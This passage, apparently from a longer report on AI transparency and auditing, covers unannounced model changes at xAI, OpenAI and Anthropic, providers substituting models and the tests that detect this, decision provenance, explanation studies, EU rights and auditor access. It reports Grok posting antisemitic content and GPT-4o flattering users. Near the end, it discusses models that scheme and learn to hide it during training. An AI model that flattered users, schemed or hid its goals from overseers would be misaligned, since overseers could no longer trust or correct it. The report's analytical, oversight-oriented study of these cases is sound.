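On 14 May 2025 somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised in a statement that VentureBeat reprinted. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change, and it has a public repository for them.

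A worse failure followed in July. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to the public instructions telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Late on 7 July, an update to other software in the system also restored some old instructions. Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and the update stayed live for 16 hours.

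xAI looked for the cause with *ablations*, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system to see what changes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines that xAI blamed. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it answered extremist posts in kind.

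The company said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If so, an auditor who compared the weights before and after the update would have found no difference. But the model still mattered, because how readily a model follows a bad instruction depends partly on its training.

Publishing the prompts did not solve the problem because the published history was incomplete. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending people, which xAI later blamed, was missing from it. The history did include the line from the 4 July weekend. Willison suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

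### An unannounced update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a retrained version under the same name. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

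OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for flattery and released it.

On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and the old model again. A saved conversation labelled only "GPT-4o, April 2025" could have come from any of them.

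The company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes, but this may not help when a company misjudges what a change will do.

### Three changes to Claude Code

A case from 2026 shows how hard such changes can be to find even for the company that made them. In March and April, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

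| Change | Dates | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but less capable answers |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| A system prompt instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one test of quality |

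The changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic had announced the first change inside the product. The second was a mistake, so nobody could have entered it in a log of decisions. It passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments kept staff from noticing it. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

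Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the third change. Engineers found the 3% drop only when they removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to the tool's system prompt.

None of this affected the API, so an auditor testing the same models there would have found nothing wrong, even though Claude Code users had good reason to complain.

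### Answers that were weaker on purpose

Anthropic has also weakened some answers deliberately. In June 2026 the system card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed that the service would limit the model's effectiveness on some requests about developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that users would still get an answer, with no sign that anything was being held back. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

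Outsiders would have struggled to discover this for themselves. If an auditor had sent 200 requests that resembled ordinary traffic, the chance that even one was affected would have been

1 − (1 − 0.0003)²⁰⁰ ≈ 6%

After heavy criticism, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Willison quotes the company's promise that these requests would openly go to Opus 4.8 instead and that the API would return a reason. He welcomed this but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

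### Does a provider use the model it names?

A model's name may not identify the model that answers. DeepSeek (2026) announced in September that requests for its V4 Pro model would soon go to the newer V4.1 Flash. After users objected, DeepSeek kept V4 Pro available, but it did redirect requests for the older V4 Flash. A software company that missed the announcement and logged only the model name it requested would have an inaccurate record of which model assessed its applicants.

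DeepSeek was open about the change, but other providers might not be. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider can advertise one model but, deliberately or by accident, use another, such as a smaller one from the same family.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether unofficial resellers of access to leading models supplied the models they advertised. These resellers' services had been used in 187 academic papers. The researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers by sending specially written questions and comparing the answers, which serve as a *fingerprint*, with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the fingerprint did not match the advertised model.

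The team set up three honest services and three dishonest ones to measure the test's errors. The test wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed the dishonest ones 5% of the time. For a second test, which checks whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, the corresponding rates were 4.67% and 18.67%. These rates come from only six services, so the tests could do worse on an unfamiliar substitute.

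A fingerprint match does not prove which model a service is running, and Zhang and colleagues treat it only as supporting evidence. At two resellers, the fingerprint of the supposed GPT-5 matched that of a small open model with 9 billion weights. Yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, much better than anyone would expect from such a small model. The resellers may have used some other model that the fingerprint test misidentified.

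A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee normal behaviour either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. The resellers may have saved money by turning down the model's reasoning. A lower default reasoning setting had similarly reduced Claude Code's quality. The study covered only unofficial resellers, so its results don't show how often official providers substitute models.

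A provider that uses a cheaper model for only some requests is harder to catch. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test for this that works on models with public weights. The auditor runs the advertised model on her own computer and calculates how surprising each answer from the provider would be if that model had written it. The surprise of a token is −ln(probability), as in the loss used for membership inference. Suppose an answer has a total surprise of 58, while the model's own probabilities predict 40 on average with a standard deviation of 5:

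score = (58 − 40) ÷ 5 = 3.6

The test counts outliers, which are answers with scores above 3. Honest providers also differ in their settings, such as *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Changing the temperature shifts the scores of all answers together, whereas occasional substitution produces a few outliers. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the scores are centred on zero before counting the outliers. In one version, more than 5 outliers among 200 answers raised an alarm.

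Across 26 services the team considered honest, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. Two earlier methods detected none of these substitutions in the short-answer setups where the team tried them. One of them, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), ranks a provider's answers among answers the auditor generates herself. The team had adapted both methods to allow for many honest settings, which makes them less sensitive.

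The hardest substitute to catch was the previous release of the same model. When that release wrote a quarter of 200 longer answers, the test caught it 98% of the time on an outside provider's service but only 7% of the time on the developer's own platform. With short answers, the test caught it about three-quarters of the time on both. The test also raised an alarm in 79–99% of audits of a service that openly added its own system prompt, so an alarm shows that the service is unusual in some way, but not that the provider swapped the model. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the test on GPT-6 Astra, because its weights are secret.

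An auditor could get stronger evidence with the provider's cooperation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses verifiable computation, in which the provider has to show how it computed an answer. This caught a substituted model on more than 40% of individual requests and a quantised model on at least 1.3%. If a provider quantised the model for every request, 200 checks at the 1.3% rate would catch it about 93% of the time (1 − 0.987²⁰⁰). The estimated false-alarm rate was below 1 in 100,000 per request, but this was statistically extrapolated from only thousands of requests.

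### Supply chains that no company can see in full

Even if every company in Ana's case is honest, none of them can see the whole process. The bank knows what the loan officer did but may not know which model the software company rents, and the model's developer may not know that a bank uses it for mortgages.

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) describe this problem in *Decision Provenance* for connected systems, such as those that manage traffic in smart cities. They point out that people usually lose sight of data once it passes from one program or organisation to another. It can then be hard to work out where something went wrong, who was responsible, or even which companies were involved.

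In 2023 Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extended this analysis to AI in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. They call the point in a supply chain beyond which a company can't see the *accountability horizon*. A company may know its direct suppliers and customers but not its suppliers' suppliers. So even if every company gave an honest account, there would still be gaps at the points where one company supplies another.

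Customers may not know that another company supplied the original model. In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A user found the Kimi name in the product's technical data, and Cursor's staff confirmed that Composer 2 was based on Kimi. They said that most of the computing for the final model had gone into their own training, so it may well have behaved differently from Kimi. But until the disclosure, a customer who wanted to check the original model's documentation would not have known which model to look up.

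Singh and colleagues proposed *decision provenance*, a record of what went into each decision, how it was made and what followed from it. For Ana, the software company could create a reference number that stays with her application. Under that number, the companies would record:

- the figures that went into the prompt, and the version of the lending manual
- a hash of the system prompt
- the model that answered, its settings and any switch by a safety filter
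- the risk estimate and the limit
- what the officer did, and how long it took

The hash would let a court later check that the software company had handed over the right system prompt, without making the prompt public. An engineer could use the same record to compare refusals before and after an update.

Decision provenance is a proposal, and Singh and colleagues leave much of the engineering to future research. The record would also contain sensitive financial details, so the bank would have to limit who could read it. The biggest obstacle is probably that every company has to take part, and a small software company has little power to make a large developer disclose when it changes a model or a filter.

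### Limits, overrides and incentives

The bank adds its own choices to what the other companies deliver. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues, who studied workplace AI that finds and shares knowledge, argue that people need to know how the organisation uses such a system and what results from that use over time, as well as how the system works internally.

A fixed limit can have different effects after a model update. Suppose 40 of 1,000 applicants have estimated risks between 23% and 25%, just below the bank's limit. If an update raises every estimate by 2 percentage points, the bank will refuse those 40 people as well, even though its records will correctly show that the limit has not changed.

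The final decision also depends on how staff use the recommendation. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had produced some wrong scores, and the workers were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They had other information about the families and evidently used it.

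Human judgement can also introduce bias. In Kentucky, a risk score determined whether the recommended default was to release a defendant without money bail. Alex Albright found in 2019 that judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with similar, moderate risk scores. An audit of the scores alone would not have shown this difference.

Incentives affect how often staff disagree with a system. The safest course for Ana's loan officer is to follow every refusal the system recommends. If the officer approves her against the recommendation and she defaults, the bank can trace the loss to the officer, but nobody will find out if she is refused and would have repaid.

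A low override rate is therefore ambiguous. If officers change only 2 recommendations in 100, the model may be very good, or the officers may not be reading the files. The bank could check whether officers are reading them by occasionally inserting a fictional application with an obviously wrong recommendation. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by adding images of weapons to their X-ray screens.

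Outsiders can rarely see whether companies do any of this. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement that AI poses risks. They found none for 32% of the top 100 companies and estimate that they would find none for 62% of the top 1,000. A company may manage a risk well without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing, so these figures are better evidence about disclosure than about safety.

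### New York's hiring law

New York City tried to make employers disclose more about the automated tools they use to screen people for jobs or promotions. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires them to have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year, to publish a summary of the results and to notify candidates. The main figure in the audit is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 20% of women and 25% of men, the ratio for women is 20 ÷ 25, or 0.8.

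However, the law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer could have to publish an audit while another, using the same software, decides it is exempt because its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many. Outsiders can't see how much weight the recruiters give the score.

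In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. We can't tell from this how many employers broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers call this *null compliance* because the absence of a report can't be interpreted as either compliance or a violation.

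In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations but had received only two in two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody told them it had scored them.

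## Who can use the information, and who should have access to it?

The information people need depends on the decision they face, and much of what developers publish is mainly useful to people who build AI products. Some information is safer to give to an auditor than to publish, but then everyone else has to trust the auditor.

### A survey of users, builders and policymakers

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith and colleagues asked 400 people what they wanted to know about generative AI and whether they could find it out. Of these, 250 were end-users, 94 were builders (developers and product staff) and 56 were policymakers. Only 28% of the end-users thought current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers.

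All three groups mostly wanted the same things, above all accurate answers and protection for their personal data, but they differed in what they could find. Participants rated the importance of 13 kinds of information and said whether an AI tool they used provided each one. The team converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. For end-users, average importance was 81.9 and average availability was 46.9%, a gap of 35 points. Builders gave similar importance ratings but reported much higher availability, so their gap was about half as large.

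Knowing where to look probably explains part of this difference. Anyone can download a system card, but only 29% of end-users had heard of or used one, compared with 73% of builders. More documents of the same kind would do little to help the other 71%. The largest gap for end-users was 55 points, for an indication of how confident the system is in its answer.

These gaps are rough because each is a rating minus a percentage and excludes everyone who answered "I don't know". For independent audits, 121 of the 400 participants gave that answer.

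The recruitment also limits the results. The team found 290 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and 110 through its own professional networks. Policymakers came mostly from the networks, so they may know more about AI documentation than policymakers in general. The paper is inconsistent about where most builders came from, naming Prolific in the main text and the networks in the appendix. The difference between 28% and 53% is too large to be due to chance, but neither figure is a reliable estimate for all users or all builders.

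More importantly, the end-users in this survey were people who use generative AI themselves, as the loan officer does in Ana's case. Nobody asked people like Ana, whom others use AI to assess, what they needed to know.

Needs also changed with the task. When end-users imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is, 12% named the limits on what the system should be used for as one of the three most useful kinds of information. When they imagined asking about a long headache, 44% did. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) makes a similar point about company reports. Investors, governments, campaigners and researchers make different decisions, so a single report is unlikely to serve them all.

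### Do explanations improve decisions?

Explanations were among the most popular kinds of information in the survey. To find out whether they help, researchers have to measure how often people accept the AI's correct answers separately from how often they accept its wrong ones.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people with a high-school education science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. The paper's accuracy figures imply these results:

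| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The table supports this only weakly, because the full reasoning helped people accept correct answers but hardly changed how often they accepted wrong ones. Each condition had only 25 participants, so differences of 5 or 6 points in the last column could easily be due to chance. Still, arguments on both sides look promising, and a bank could easily try them with its loan officers.

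*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of the danger. In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when they saw links to sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves.

Other experiments found that explanations helped people catch mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw only the model's prediction got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%. When the model was wrong, people answered correctly 47.5% of the time with an explanation and 27.5% without one. The explanations may have helped because an LSAT question usually contains everything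 a reader needs to check the argument.

Radiologists can check an explanation against the scan. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI, and by 7.2 points over a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The 7.2-point gain is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for the doctors' experience and skills.

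The format affected how often radiologists followed wrong advice. Some got a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the first diagnosis was wrong, they followed it in 63–80% of cases, compared with about 30% for the step-by-step explanations. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering anything else.

A good explanation can make a mistake more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of 100 chest-imaging cases with 10 readers. Better explanations multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 1.71. At that ratio, if readers accepted half of the wrong suggestions with a poor explanation, they would accept about 63% with a better one. Readers with more expertise were less likely to be misled.

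Sometimes an explanation makes little difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with an AI prediction. When they were also shown which parts of the image had influenced the prediction, they were right 88.5% of the time, an increase that could be due to chance.

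The largest review so far is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of 420 papers. AI agents carried out most of the meta-analysis. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

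People could have made that larger gain without learning to spot errors. Suppose an officer is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%. If an explanation led the officer to follow the AI every time, the officer's accuracy would rise by 20 points, even though the officer would accept all of the AI's mistakes. Palod and colleagues prevented this kind of gain by making half of the answers wrong.

Explanations therefore seem most useful when readers can check them. Ana's loan officer can check "her debt is three times her income" against Ana's file, but can't check "applicants with this profile often default" without the bank's data.

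### What an applicant can demand in the EU

If Ana had applied to a bank in Vienna, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would give her a right to an explanation. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the case about the €10 phone contract. It ruled that the customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data to reach the result.

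A general description of credit scoring would therefore not be enough. A useful answer might tell Ana that the system used her income, debts and address, and that with €5,000 less debt her estimated risk would have been 24%, just under the limit. The Court also ruled out an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a trade secret.

The words "solely by automated means" could still exclude Ana, because a loan officer confirmed the refusal. In 2023 the Court held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An officer's quick confirmation would not remove Ana's right in that case, but she might need records of how often officers overrule the score to prove that they rely heavily on it. Where the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply, she can usually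 also contest the refusal and ask for a person to review it, which may help her more than the explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act would cover her more clearly. It applies to decisions based on the output of certain *high-risk* systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final decision. The bank would have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

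It is unclear whether Ana has this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as lending. The postponement covers the chapter that defines and regulates these systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so Ana could argue that she already has the right. The bank could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until the definition applies.

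Both rights also depend on the bank giving true reasons. Ana can check whether the bank used the correct income, but she cannot test whether €5,000 less debt would have changed the estimate. A regulator with access to the system could test that.

### When publication does harm

Privacy is a good reason not to publish some information. A public log of the bank's decisions, for example, would reveal its customers' debts. Totals for each group, like those Amsterdam gave journalists for its welfare model, avoid most of this problem.

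Security is a good reason to keep some details of safeguards secret. If a developer published the weaknesses of the filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, attackers could use them to get past it. Publishing how often a loan model wrongly refuses people in each neighbourhood would not give attackers similar help.

Organisations also worry about *gaming*, in which people use what they know about a system to get a result they don't deserve. The risk depends on the input. If the bank announces that it counts debt, some applicants will pay off debts before they apply, and most of them will become safer borrowers. But if it announces that people who apply in the morning get better scores, applicants will switch to mornings, making the score less accurate. Publication does the most damage to rules that rely on something easy to fake, and such a rule may be a poor basis for refusing a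 mortgage anyway.

Cofone and Strandburg are as wary of claims about gaming as of claims about trade secrecy. They describe the problem as one between a *principal* and an *agent*, who is supposed to act for the principal but also has their own interests, as a house seller's estate agent does. Organisations that make important decisions about people are, to varying degrees, agents of the public, and secrecy makes it harder for the public to notice when these organisations put their own interests first.

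They treat both gaps in error rates between groups and imbalances between kinds of mistake as warning signs. Suppose a bank wrongly approves 10 applicants who default and wrongly refuses 150 who would have repaid. The bank loses money on the defaults, while the wrong refusals mostly harm the applicants. To avoid further disclosure, the bank would have to justify the imbalance, perhaps by showing that one default costs it as much as it earns on 15 good loans.

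The bank doesn't find out which of the people it refused would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of them and wait, or check whether applicants it refused later repaid another lender, but both methods take years and the second misses anyone who never got a loan. Refusal rates by group are available immediately, but they don't show which refusals were mistakes.

The argument also doesn't show that any particular claim of secrecy is false, but it gives courts a reason to ask for specifics, which xAI failed to provide in its challenge to California's disclosure law. Cofone and Strandburg want different disclosures for different audiences. Ana could get the facts that affected her own result, the public could get error rates and the system's purpose, and an auditor could see individual files and the details of safeguards.

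### What an auditor can do with different kinds of access

An auditor who promises confidentiality can see material that would be harmful to publish. But the public usually gets only her conclusions and can't check how she reached them. How much the public can rely on those conclusions depends on the access she had.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to a model. With *black-box* access, an auditor can send requests and read the answers. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probability of each token. *White-box* access covers the weights and activations and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Records of the training are a separate matter, because even full access to the weights doesn't include them. An auditor investigating whether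 Ana's neighbourhood counted against her could use each kind of access differently:

| Access | What the auditor could do | What she still couldn't establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests and answers | Send pairs of applications that differ only in the neighbourhood, and count the refusals | Why the results differ |
| Token probabilities | Detect a difference too small to change most answers | Which part of the model causes it |
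| Weights and activations | Suppress features related to the neighbourhood and see whether the refusals change | Which training examples led to those features |
| Training data and records | Check whether the gap appeared after fine-tuning, and on which files | What nobody recorded |

Token probabilities can save an auditor a lot of work. Suppose the model answers with a single word, and the probability of "refuse" is 10% for one version of an application and 40% for the other. An auditor who sees the probabilities needs one request for each version, while one who sees only the words would need about 500 in total to estimate both figures to within 5 percentage points.

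Black-box access also varies in which version of the model auditors can test and for how long. An auditor who tests the public version may only find out that a filter blocks dangerous requests. If she tests a version without filters or refusals, she can find out what the model would do if someone got past them. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside organisations had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while some evaluations last more than 20 working days.

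More access carries more risk for the developer. Even token probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and architecture. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from a British defence think tank, lists dangers that include theft of the model, stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends. Google supported the project, but these are ordinary security problems with familiar precautions. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let the auditor run approved tools there, give her an account that expires, and show her the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room.

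### Reviewing the training run

Most outside tests look at the finished model or a version close to it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this may be too late to detect *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A model might show signs of scheming partway through training and later learn to hide them. Apollo Research, which tests models for this behaviour, proposes three kinds of review:

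- **Checkpoint tests.** Outsiders run these themselves, or the developer runs them on the outsiders' behalf.
- **Data inspections.** Outsiders examine the fine-tuning examples, the tasks used in reinforcement learning and the model's attempts at those tasks.
- **Process reviews.** The developer records what went wrong during training and how it responded.

The last of these could reveal something that no test of the finished model would show. Suppose a model has a hidden fault that a test misses 10% of the time. The developer sees the model fail, changes the training and tests again. If none of the changes fixes the fault and each test is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is

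1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If a model passes a test on the twentieth attempt, the developer can honestly report that the released version passed, but an auditor who knows about the earlier attempts would trust that result much less. Apollo Research is particularly worried about developers who see alarming reasoning in a model's chain of thought and respond by training the model on nicer-looking examples. After enough repetitions, the reasoning may look fine whether or not the model's goals have changed.

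Training records contain some of a company's most valuable secrets. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that someone could pass on in a few sentences, such as a new training method. A developer can protect training data by limiting how much of it leaves its computers, but once an auditor has learned a method, the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Apollo Research therefore suggests that auditors start with old training runs, or with only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

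The case for these reviews is still partly speculative. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to detect during training, and when it made the proposal in July 2026, nobody had seen this kind of persistent scheming outside experiments. It also plans to do such reviews itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. But checkpoint tests that developers run on an outsider's behalf would take few resources to try and needn't delay a release. A record of failed attempts would also be useful for ordinary faults, such as a gap in refusals between neighbourhoods.

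### Who hires the auditor?

Charnock and colleagues note that developers often invite outside assessments that no law requires. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice, so their access depends largely on the terms the developer offers.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes in unusual detail the terms the company set for outside testers. They sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results, but a tester who hopes for another contract still has a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

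The terms on publication are more restrictive. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released require testers to get its written approval before publishing, and treat the testers' own work as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers, including METR and Apollo Research, have published reports after this review. But the excerpts don't limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing approval, so it could also use the clause to hold back an embarrassing finding.

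A regulator could choose the auditor and pay her from a fee charged to all developers, which would remove most of her incentive to please a particular company. The company could still ask her to cut genuine secrets, but she would decide whether to publish the report's conclusions and would mark each cut.
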